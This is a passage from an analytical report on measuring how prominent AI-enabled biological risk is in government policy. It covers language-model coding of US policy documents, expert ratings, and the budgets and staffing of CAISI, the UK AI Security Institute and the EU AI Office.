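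There is little evidence on how well language models code policy documents. The MIT team chose its model after a pilot test described in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* from CSET, the Georgetown research center behind the AGORA archive. The test compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. According to Hung and colleagues, all six documents came from American jurisdictions, so the pilot did not test how well the model reads a British white paper or an EU regulation. A larger validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reported on data from March 2026.

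### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues took the model's scores for their 684 documents, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. For each risk they calculated two shares:

Breadth = *M* / *N*

Depth = *G* / *M*

*N* is the number of documents, *M* is the number that mention the risk at all (a score of 2 or 3), and *G* is the number with good coverage (a score of 3). Breadth is *M*/*N* and depth is *G*/*M*. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, breadth is 112/684, or 16.4%, and depth is 48/112, or 42.9%. The category ranks tenth of 24 by breadth and third by depth. Federal documents mention it less often than many other risks, but those that do are unusually likely to set out measures.

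| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to deploy) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
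| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |

No risk reaches 50% depth, so most documents that mention a given risk do so only briefly. No document mentions the welfare of AI systems.

Weapons' third place for depth is fragile. If the model had scored one of the category's 48 documents "minimal" instead of "good", weapons would drop to fourth, behind discrimination. If it had scored two more "good", weapons would rise to second. The tenth place for breadth is much more secure, because the category would have to lose 22 documents or gain 12 to change rank. Hung and colleagues advise caution about depth where few documents mention a risk, and only 38 mention toxic content, which ranks first for depth.

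Depth can also rise without any government doing more. If agencies had never written 30 of the documents that mention weapons in passing, depth would be 59% (48/82) instead of 43%, although no policy measure would be different. Multiplying breadth by depth avoids this because the number of documents that mention the risk cancels out, leaving *G*/*N*, the share of all documents that treat the risk in detail. For weapons this share is 7.0%, which ties for seventh place. It is probably the best single figure for comparing countries, with breadth and depth reported alongside to explain it.

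The weapons row may also contain a mistake. An appendix to the paper prints the definition of weapons misuse beside the name for fraud and scams, and the definition of fraud beside the name for weapons. If only the definitions were swapped, the figures above are right. But if the counts belong with the definitions, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks and 62 treat them well, which would put the category seventh by breadth and sixth by depth. The two risks would be easy to mix up because their numbering differs across MIT's own publications. Weapons are 4.3 on the Repository's website and 4.2 in the company study by Saeri and colleagues. Only 20% of the documents coded as "fraud" mention finance, which is surprisingly low for fraud but unremarkable for weapons. This is weak evidence that the counts are swapped, since many AI fraud bills are about impersonation or sexual images. Reading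 ten documents from each group should show whether they are.

Even the right figure would cover more than biology. Adding the "dangerous capabilities" row doesn't help, because that category is just as mixed and some documents appear in both. Between 123 and 235 documents mention at least one of the two risks, depending on the overlap.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the model does not identify "governance failure" reliably enough to support the finding that it is one of the most covered risks. More generally, it warns that the model tends to credit documents with coverage when they contain governance language, so the count of 267 documents in the table's second row is probably too high. False mentions inflate breadth and usually lower depth. For example, if 32 of the 112 weapons documents were false mentions, with 29 scored "minimal" and 3 scored "good", the true depth would be 45/80,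 or 56%, and the true breadth would be 12%.

### The comparison with expert ratings

Hung and colleagues then compared the documents with the views of 272 experts in a Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, which keeps prominent people from dominating and lets participants correct their mistakes. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

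For each pair of a sector and a risk, the researchers calculated a divergence:

Divergence = (rating − 1)/4 − sector share

The sector share is the proportion of the documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. For fraud and finance, the experts' median rating was 5, which is rescaled to 1, and the sector share was 20%, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Each sector's overall gap is the root mean square of its 24 divergences, one per risk, which gives large divergences extra weight. Finance had the largest gap. The experts' median rating for it was 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on each broad domain of risk mentioned finance.

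Another version replaces the sector share with the geometric mean of the share and an adjusted depth. This lowers the values for sectors that many documents mention briefly, such as national security and information, and widens their gaps. In this version, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

Hung and colleagues warn that a rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, so the scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap. Most scores are positive whatever the government does, because experts rated most sectors medium or high and few documents mention more than a handful of sectors. Finance and health care also have extensive general regulation, which AGORA leaves out. A large gap is a reason to look for other rules for the sector, but it doesn't show that the sector lacks protection.

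Neglect of particular risks should be judged against expert ratings of the risks themselves, not of sectors, and the same panel rated both. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts expected the most severe harm in 2025–2030 from dangerous capabilities (ninth by breadth in the federal documents), competitive dynamics (fourth), weapons and cyberattacks (tenth), power centralization (twenty-first), and false information (eleventh). Power centralization looks the most neglected by far, and weapons and cyberattacks don't stand out.

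But like the codebook, the expert ratings don't separate biological risks from other kinds of mass harm. MIT Sloan reports that the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks or other mass harm at 12% over five years, even if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without anyone making a pathogen, so the 12%, like the 112 documents, is not specific to biology.

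### Five models and three judges

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tested how much the choice of model matters. Working at the Japan AI Safety Institute, they compared the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and a French strategic review. Their codebook had 15 categories of activity, such as safety evaluation and international cooperation.

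ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities in each document and sorted them into the categories. Five other models, from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, then worked from these extracts with identical prompts and settings. For each category, each model summarized both documents, described their differences and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

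The scores still varied a lot from model to model, especially on labeling AI-generated content. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, those with the Biden order and the Trump plan, and the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues attribute part of this to prompts that defined the scale only briefly and gave no scored examples. They recommend using several models together and treating the output as a draft for people to check.

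The three judges also agreed less closely than the paper reports. On security in the plan comparison, they gave scores of 0, 2 and 3. Two judges differed by about 0.8 points on average across every category and both pairs, and by almost 1 point on the Trump plan. So the models did worse than a second human judge would have, but not by as much as a gap of 1 to 2 points suggests. The judges also read the models' extracts and summaries before scoring, which may have pulled their scores toward the models'.

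The test probably understates how much model choice matters in practice, because all five models worked from one extraction. If ChatGPT overlooked a paragraph on pathogens, none of them could have found it. Using several models cancels out only the mistakes they don't share. A similarity score also doesn't measure prominence. If the British agenda discusses biological risk at length and an American document never mentions it, the pair scores 0, just as it would if only the American document discussed it.

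Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, likewise warn that the scores commercial models give to AI bills change with the prompt and the model. At a minimum, a comparison of countries should therefore use the same model, prompt and codebook version throughout. These steps are not enough if the model codes one country's documents more accurately than another's.

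### When errors differ between countries

Suppose a model marks paragraphs as covering biological risk or not. Let *p* be the true share that do, *s* the proportion of those that the model finds, and *f* the proportion of the other paragraphs that it marks by mistake. Then:

Measured share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *s* and *f* are the same in two countries, the gap between their measured shares is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the model's errors shrink a true gap of 10 points to a measured gap of 8 but don't reverse it.

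A difference in *s* creates a false gap, as it did with the keyword list that found more of the American documents than of the EU ones. A difference in *f* does the same. Suppose the true share is 20% in both the United States and the EU, and the model finds 90% of the relevant paragraphs in each. It wrongly marks 2% of the other American paragraphs but 12% of the EU ones, perhaps because EU documents are full of the risk-management language that caused errors in MIT's model. The measured shares are then 19.6% and 27.6%, an apparent EU lead of eight points where there is no difference. Coding more documents would make this false result look more certain.

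The remedy is for people to code a random sample from each country, without seeing the model's labels, and to use the difference as a correction:

Corrected share = model's share of all paragraphs + (people's share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

In an example with 1,000 paragraphs each from the US and the EU, the model misses 4 relevant paragraphs in each sample and wrongly marks 3 US and 20 EU paragraphs as relevant.

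| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share of all 1,000 | 19.6% | 27.6% |
| Size of hand-coded sample | 200 | 200 |
| People's count in the sample | 40 | 40 |
| Model's count in the sample | 39 | 56 |
| Correction | +0.5 points | −8.0 points |
| Corrected share | 20.1% | 19.6% |
| 95% margin of error | ±2.3 points | ±4.2 points |

The eight-point lead disappears. Using only the 200 hand-coded paragraphs would give a margin of error of about 5 points in each jurisdiction. Using the model as well cuts that by more than half for the American documents, where it makes few mistakes, but hardly at all for the EU ones.

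Correcting the model's results with a human-coded sample only works if the sample includes paragraphs the model left unmarked, since otherwise nobody finds what it missed. The same people should code both countries, because if separate teams disagree about whether "systemic risk" includes pathogens, the correction will carry their disagreement into the result. The correction only brings the results closer to the human coders' judgment, so the coders need a decent kappa first.

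Depth takes more hand coding than breadth because it concerns only the documents that mention the risk. Hung and colleagues found a breadth of 16.4% for weapons. At that rate, a random sample of 100 documents would include about 16 that mention the risk, and an estimate of depth from those would have a margin of error of roughly 24 points either way. It's more efficient to sample heavily from the documents that the model marked and lightly from the rest, then weight each group by its real size.

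## Measuring prominence by budget lines

Budgets should be a better guide to prominence than word counts, since governments can publish text more freely than they can spend money. But one program can have several budget figures, for different stages, years or sources of money, and news reports tend to call each one "the budget". CAISI, the American testing center, has at least five, ranging from $10 million to $28 million.

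### Requested, authorized, appropriated, spent

In the United States, the president requests a sum for each program. Congress can authorize the program, which gives it a legal basis and often a maximum budget, but no money. Congress then appropriates money, usually in a separate act each year. The agency spends the money by hiring people and signing contracts, and makes some of the payments in later years. A center authorized at $20 million therefore receives none of that money until Congress appropriates it, and Congress may appropriate less.

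Britain and the EU have similar stages under other names. The British Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years in a spending review, Parliament votes the money one year at a time, and departments later report their outturn, or actual spending. The EU's annual budget gives two figures for each line. Commitments cap the value of the contracts the Commission may sign that year, and payments cap what it may pay out. A three-year contract for €9 million counts in full as commitments in the first year, but payments that year might be only €2 million.

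Requests show what a president or ministry wants, and outturn shows what happened. Appropriations are usually the best basis for comparing priorities, since they come out of a real contest for limited money and appear sooner than outturn. The important thing is to use the same stage for every country, and CAISI's figures come from several:

| CAISI figure | What it is | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated, as a maximum |
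| $11 million | NIST's starting point for its 2027 request | Agency's own baseline |
| About $15 million | Fiscal 2026, with half of a two-year loan | Appropriated plus borrowed |
| $20 million a year | A bill in the House of Representatives | Proposed authorization |
| $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested |

The president signed the 2026 act on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the newsletter writer fedbudgetguy. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress attached to the act, which told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still comply. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's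 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The $11 million and $28 million figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget director and its head of policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the 2027 request as $27 million, with the same $11 million base but an increase of $16 million instead of $17 million. The difference may only be rounding. Mixing sources matters more when calculating growth. An increase to $28 million is 155% from the $11 million base, but 180% from the appropriated $10 million.

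The $15 million includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and adds half of it to the 2026 appropriation. The total is a fair estimate of what the center can spend this year, but a poor measure of what Congress chose to give it. If CAISI repays the loan out of later appropriations, an analyst who counts both the loan and those appropriations will count some of the money twice.

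The $20 million appears in H.R. 9363, a bill that would also write CAISI into law. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason, a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling, which was $20 million. If the rule was the reason, the figure in the bill is weak evidence of how highly its supporters rank AI testing.

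IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan. That figure is relevant to whether CAISI is underfunded, but it doesn't belong to any of these stages.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. A House committee had marked up its spending bill by June, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out the Senate panel's version, but both are recommendations. On November 8, ABC News still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. That would be expected if Congress had missed its deadline, because stopgap laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's level. Until there is a final act, the $28 million should appear in a comparison only as a request.

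### Eight times or almost six

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds the AI Security Institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2025, DSIT planned £60 million a year for the next four years, enough to maintain the institute's current operations. DSIT warned that actual spending may differ from these figures, because it may move money between years or away from underperforming programs.

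ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both are right on their own terms. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the British budget is this many times CAISI's:

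| CAISI's budget | Against £66 million ($89 million) | Against £60 million ($81 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, appropriated | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| $11 million, NIST's baseline | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| $15 million, with the loan | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| $28 million, requested for 2027 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Transformer's ratio of six matches a comparison of £66 million with $15 million. ABC News gives the American figure as $10 million, so its ratio of eight probably uses the £60 million British figure. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the loan.

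America's fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026 and Britain's 2025/26 from April 2025 to March 2026, so they share only six months. The American year covers half of each of two British years, in which the British institute's budgets are £66 million and £60 million. Half of each adds up to £63 million, or 8.5 times the $10 million.

Exchange rates add some noise to these comparisons. £66 million is $83 million at $1.25 to the pound and $89 million at $1.35, though the institute can hire the same people either way. Economists often use purchasing power parity instead, a rate that equalizes the price of a typical basket of goods and values the pound a little higher than the market does, at perhaps $1.40 to $1.50. But that basket differs from what a testing institute buys, which is engineers' labor and computing time. IFP assumes that each technical employee at CAISI costs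 about $350,000 all-in, so $10 million would pay for about 29 of them and nothing else. Inflation matters more over longer periods. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million planned for 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 money.

### The budget as a share

A budget ratio of 8 compares testing capacity, because two institutes that examine the same few models face similar costs whatever the size of their countries. Comparing priority requires dividing each budget by a convenient total such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

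American GDP is about $31 trillion and British GDP about £3 trillion. CAISI's $10 million is 32 cents for every $1 million of GDP, while the British institute's £66 million is £22 for every £1 million. Relative to GDP, the British budget is about 68 times as large, or about 45 times if the loan counts. If Congress grants the 2027 request in full and the British budget is £60 million, the ratio is about 22. These comparisons don't require an exchange rate because each country's budget and GDP are in the same currency.

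GDP overstates how much a government can spend if it taxes lightly, as the US does by European standards. IFP therefore used total government budgets and found that the US would spend $850 million a year on its testing center, CAISI, if it matched Britain's share. That figure is hard to reproduce. British public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending is about $7 trillion, so £66 million in Britain is the same share as about $340 million in the US. IFP may have used a narrower British total. Even the lower figure is 34 times what CAISI gets, so the US still spends a much smaller share of its budget on its testing center than Britain does.

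An AI institute's share of its parent organization's budget can show its priority within that organization, but it is a poor basis for comparing countries whose parent organizations do different work. Gates and Szakal put NIST's budget, excluding projects chosen by individual members of Congress, at $1,184 million for 2026 and the request for 2027 at $854 million. CAISI's share would rise from 0.9% to 3.3%, much more steeply than its dollar budget, because the administration wants to expand the center while cutting the rest of NIST. That is strong evidence of priority within NIST, but the share can't be compared with the British institute's 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget. DSIT pays for the country's research councils, space agency and weather forecasters, whereas NIST is a single agency concerned mainly with measurement. The larger American share therefore doesn't show that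 the United States gives AI testing higher priority than Britain does.

All of this funding is still for AI testing in general. The 2027 request lists testing for "chemical/biological-related threats" as one use of the money, along with cybersecurity, Chinese models and the state of AI progress, but doesn't divide the money among them. The British allocation isn't divided by risk either.

### Britain's biosecurity package

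In October 2026, Britain announced something that looks much closer to a budget for AI-enabled biological risk. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring disease and developing medicines against priority pathogens. The lab also gets contributions worth up to £200 million from AI companies.

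According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit that uses advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its research is meant to cover a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". AI is mainly a tool for reducing risk here, since the lab would be useful against a natural flu pandemic even if no model ever helped anyone make a weapon.

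techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, groups the initiative with three other items as "AI security", for a total of £415 million:

| Item | £ million | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Mainly a tool against disease, with AI-enabled threats in scope |
| Disease monitoring and medicines | 65 | None stated |
| AI Security Institute, additional money | 120 | The danger to test for |
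| National Cyber Shield | 60 | A tool for defending networks |
| National vulnerability center | 70 | A tool for finding security flaws |

Biology gets 40% of this total, more than cyber defense or the testing institute, which makes it prominent in Britain's plans for AI and security. But only the £120 million, 29% of the total, is clearly for reducing dangers from AI. Adding up everything called "AI security" therefore measures spending on AI and security together, a much broader subject than AI risk.

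There is still a reasonable case for counting the lab. If a model's safeguards fail and someone releases an engineered pathogen, fast detection and vaccines may matter more than another round of testing, and the Cabinet Office cites new risks from AI as part of the reason for founding the lab. But applying this broad rule only to Britain distorts the comparison. The American agency BARDA, which funds vaccines and treatments against biological threats, has recently received around $1 billion a year. If Britain's £65 million for medicines and monitoring counts as spending on AI biological risk, much of BARDA's budget should too, and Britain's apparent lead disappears.

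### Rules for coding a budget line

Each budget line's purpose can be classified by what the money will buy, regardless of the program's name. A line can pay for reducing harm that AI might cause, for using AI against other harms, or for both. If a line serves both purposes and the government hasn't split it, guessing a percentage gives a false sense of precision. It is better to report a low total that excludes the line and a high total that includes it.

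These rules give a wide range of totals for biology in the October package. The lowest is the part of the AI Security Institute's additional £120 million that goes to testing models for biological misuse, and the announcement doesn't include that figure. Including the lab adds £100 million, and including the rest of the initiative brings the total to £165 million plus the institute's unknown part. A claim that Britain "is spending £165 million on AI biological risk" depends on the broadest of these definitions.

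Sums that cover several years need to be divided by the number of years before they are compared. In October 2025, DSIT announced the testing institute's next four years of funding as a single £240 million. Comparing that total with CAISI's $10 million gives a ratio of 32, which is four times too high. The October 2026 increase of £120 million is harder to convert because neither HM Treasury nor techUK gives its period. HM Treasury does give a period of three years for another item in the same package, £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year to the planned £60 million. If it covers two, it doubles the testing institute's budget to £120 million a year.

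| Period of the extra £120 million | Total a year | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio to $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £120 million | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Three years | £100 million | 13.4 | 4.8 |
| Four years | £90 million | 12.1 | 4.3 |

Until the yearly figures are clear, a comparison should give the range. It should do the same for the lab's £100 million, which is £33 million a year over three years but £20 million a year over five. "Additional" money also needs a baseline, which here is £60 million a year. The institute's four-year total therefore rises from £240 million to £360 million if the whole increase falls within that period. When a government relabels money it had already promised, the increase is zero. techUK thought that the 2026 Budget did this with funding for quantum technology, but that the Budget's money for AI security was new.

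Company gifts should be counted separately from public money. OpenAI promised the lab £100 million in computing, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant ones. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office added these to the public money and advertised "up to £300mn", and *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, Jacob Paul's article for the radio station LBC, reported the same total. But two-thirds of that total comes from the companies, so the government didn't have to choose the lab over hospitals or schools to get it.

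The value of the gifts is uncertain too. Credits may cost the company much less to honor than their list price, and the lab may never use all of them. If computing costs a company 40p for every £1 of credit and the lab uses three-quarters of a £100 million grant, the gift costs the company £30 million. The lab may save close to £75 million if it would otherwise have paid full price. Comparisons must also treat similar gifts alike. The testing institutes in both countries get access to companies' unreleased models, and no budget table includes a value for that access. Counting it as money for the lab but not for CAISI would bias the comparison in Britain's favor.

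### Why the EU has few matching lines

The EU has no close equivalent of CAISI or the British institute with its own published budget. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, so most of its officials' salaries come from the Commission's general administrative spending. Its contracts draw on broader programs, such as the Digital Europe Programme, that also pay for supercomputers and digital skills. The EU funds work against biological threats separately, much of it through HERA, its health emergency authority. HERA began with a planned €6 billion for 2022–2027, none of it budgeted for AI risk.

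Much of Europe's public spending on these subjects is also national. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, and member countries mainly pay for their own health care, policing and defense. France, for example, founded its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in 2025 by linking existing bodies, so its cost is spread over their budgets. Adding up the 27 countries' lines would take a lot of work and still miss programs like INESIA. Recording zero for the EU because no line exists would treat missing data as a sign of low priority.

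A 2025 Commission tender is easier to interpret. It invited bids for €9.08 million of outside help with evaluating general-purpose models under the AI Act. Five of its six lots cover kinds of risk: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and wider social and technical risks. The sixth is for software for testing AI agents. EU tender notices normally give each lot a maximum value, so these values should show an official split of money between AI risks, which the American and British budgets lack. The number of lots is no substitute for their values, just as the number of NIST's task groups was a poor guide to effort.

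To compare priority among risks, the denominator should be the total for the five risk lots, leaving out the testing software because it serves several of them. CBRN is still broader than biology, as it was in the text counts. The amounts are maximums, so the winning bids may be lower, and the total should be divided by the length of the contracts to give an annual figure. Most importantly, the tender covers only work the AI Office buys in. If its own officials do most of the work on cyberattacks and contractors do most of the work on CBRN, the split will exaggerate biology's priority. A fair comparison with CAISI and the British institute would count only their contracts with outside evaluators and leave out their payrolls.

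### Tagging the budget

Governments could solve this by tagging every budget line with a code that shows whether it addresses a given goal. Many already tag climate spending, and their experience shows what could go wrong with a tag for AI risk.

The best-known system is the OECD's Rio markers, which donor governments use to score each foreign aid project on climate. A project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if climate is a significant objective, and 0 if the project doesn't target it. A project gets a 2 only if the donor would not have funded it, or would have designed it differently, without the climate objective.

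Governments use the markers to measure spending, though they were only meant to describe a project's purpose. To do this, a donor has to decide how much of a project's value to count when it scores 1. The EU counts 40%, and some other donors have counted all of it. A $50 million irrigation project with that score would count as $20 million of climate aid under the EU's method and $50 million under the other.

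Donors also mark their own projects, and they have a reason to mark too many. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in poorer countries, and every marked project helps them claim progress. In 2011 the researchers Axel Michaelowa and Katharina Michaelowa checked the markers against project descriptions and found that many marked projects had little connection to climate. In 2021 the charity CARE reviewed 112 projects that donors and development banks had reported as climate adaptation, and judged that about 42% of the money should not have counted. CARE campaigns for more climate aid, so its standard may be strict, but official auditors have found a similar problem in the EU's own budget. The European Commission reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014–2020, using weights of 0%, 40% and 100%. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors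 concluded that this figure was at least €72 billion too high, mostly because of farm subsidies.

A tag for AI-enabled biological risk would run into the same problems with the British lab. The lab would probably score 1 on the OECD's test, since AI-enabled threats are one of its objectives but earlier detection and faster vaccines would be worth funding without them. Depending on the weight given to that score, the lab would add nothing, £40 million or £100 million to Britain's total. A minister who wanted to look serious about AI could report the highest figure without saying anything false.

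The abuse is easier to limit when someone outside the spending department scores the lines. Two people can code the lines separately, as with documents, and report their kappa for each tag. They should fix the weights before they see any totals, and publish every line with its score so that critics can recalculate the result. They should also limit how much a line that serves several goals can count in total. If the lab counts in full toward AI risk, pandemic preparedness and industrial policy, its £100 million will look like £300 million.

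## Measuring prominence by evaluation staff

A government that has money for AI testing may still have nobody who can do it. Testing a model for biological misuse takes a biologist who can tell whether the model's instructions would work, and an engineer who can get the best performance out of the model, since a clumsy test can make a capable model look harmless. The chemical and biological team at Britain's AI Security Institute includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers and behavioral scientists, according to the institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Another country could approve the same budget in January and still have none of these people in December, a difference that would show up in a headcount but not in a budget.

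### Who counts as staff

The simplest method is to count people, but this counts a half-time adviser the same as a full-time engineer. Full-time equivalents (FTE) weight each person by hours worked. A hypothetical team of 20, with 12 people working full time, 4 working nine days in ten and 4 working half time, has 12 + 3.6 + 2 = 17.6 FTE. Headcount and FTE probably differ little at the British institute, which has advertised for staff to work at least nine days a fortnight, but they would differ more at a body that borrows academics for a day a week.

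Counts of technical staff are much lower than total headcounts. In August 2025 the British institute had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. "Technical" also has no common definition. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, puts project managers, auditors, social scientists and forecasters in the same "technology specialist" group as machine-learning engineers. A British count might leave some of them out.

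Announced posts can take years to fill. In May 2024 the Commission said that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported. A year later, Euronews (2025) put the staff at 100, with a plan to reach 140 by December. The Office seems to have passed 140 only in 2026:

| Date | Number | Status |
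|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Announced for June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 100 | In post |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | In post, with 35 more planned by December |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | In post |
| 2027 | About 40 more | Planned, if the budget allows |

A year after the 2024 announcement, its staffing figure was still 40% higher than the actual headcount. The news site Forkast reported a total of about 165, apparently by adding the 40 posts planned for 2027 to the old figure of 125. The gap between planned and filled posts can be proportionally wider in a small unit. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts in February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, which summarizes press coverage of a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

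Borrowed staff and outside experts are harder to classify. The British institute takes civil servants on loan and people from other public bodies on secondment, and their home departments may still count them. The EU has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Counting them as staff would make the Office look over 40% larger. A workable rule is to count, in full-time equivalents (FTE), everyone whose working time the body directs, and to list advisers and contractors separately.

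### Over 100, a few dozen and more than 140

DSIT (2026), the department's annual report for the year to March 31, 2026, says that the UK AI Security Institute had grown to "over a 100 technical staff". It gives no total headcount, so the August 2025 figure of 250 is still the best one for all staff. Undated web pages are a poor source for these numbers. One of the institute's pages, with news from February 2026, still gave "over 30 technical staff", about a third of the real number.

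Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the latest official count of EU AI Office staff in mid-2026, in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her reply, which put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists five other units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", whose work is mostly not model testing.

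Journalists reported different staff numbers for the safety unit within a single week that summer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), cited a Politico count of 37. AP reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". That number is so close to the unit's existing size that AP may have mistaken its current staff for new recruits, in which case adding 38 to 140 would count the same people twice.

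The best public figure for the American center's staff is indirect. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the center. That implies the center had fewer than about 83 people if the comparison covers all staff, or fewer than about 33 if it covers only technical staff. The lower figure is close to the 29 that the center's $10 million would pay for at IFP's estimate of cost per head. A few dozen technical staff is a reasonable guess, though ABC News reports that people have since left.

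Dividing the headline numbers by one another gives nonsense. Here is Britain against the EU:

| British figure | EU figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (100) | Whole AI Office (140) | 0.7 |
| All staff (250) | Whole AI Office (140) | 1.8 |
| Technical staff (100) | Safety unit (40) | 2.5 |
| All staff (250) | Safety unit (40) | 6.3 |

The EU looks better staffed than Britain in the first row, but Britain looks six times better staffed in the last. The third row probably comes closest to comparing testing capacity, though the real ratio may be higher because the safety unit has some non-technical staff. The two groups also do different work. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as the Office's "first tool of choice", and these dialogues leave staff less time to run tests.

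### Finding the people who work on one risk

None of these totals is broken down by risk, so the share working on biology has to come from other evidence.

Team pages and job boards show how a body divides its work. The British institute's job board has separate headings for chemical and biological risk, cyber and autonomous systems, human influence, and alignment. Such pages rarely give team sizes, and people in sensitive posts may not want to be named. Job advertisements are more useful because they often describe the team the recruit will join.

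Another method is to count the people named as authors on published evaluations. If a body's reports in one year carry 60 different names and 9 of those appear on biology reports, biology gets 15%. An author with one biology report and three cyber reports should count as a quarter of a person for biology. This method is likely to understate biology, since a detailed account of how a model helps with pathogens could help someone cause harm and so may not be published. The British team shares its findings "directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments", according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, and many of those findings may never become public papers.

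Tenders show what work a body contracts out. Dividing a contract's yearly value by the yearly cost of one evaluator gives a rough estimate of outside staff. For example, a contract worth €600,000 a year would pay for four evaluators at €150,000 each. The same calculation could give a figure for the CBRN lot in the EU's evaluation tender.

### A worked estimate

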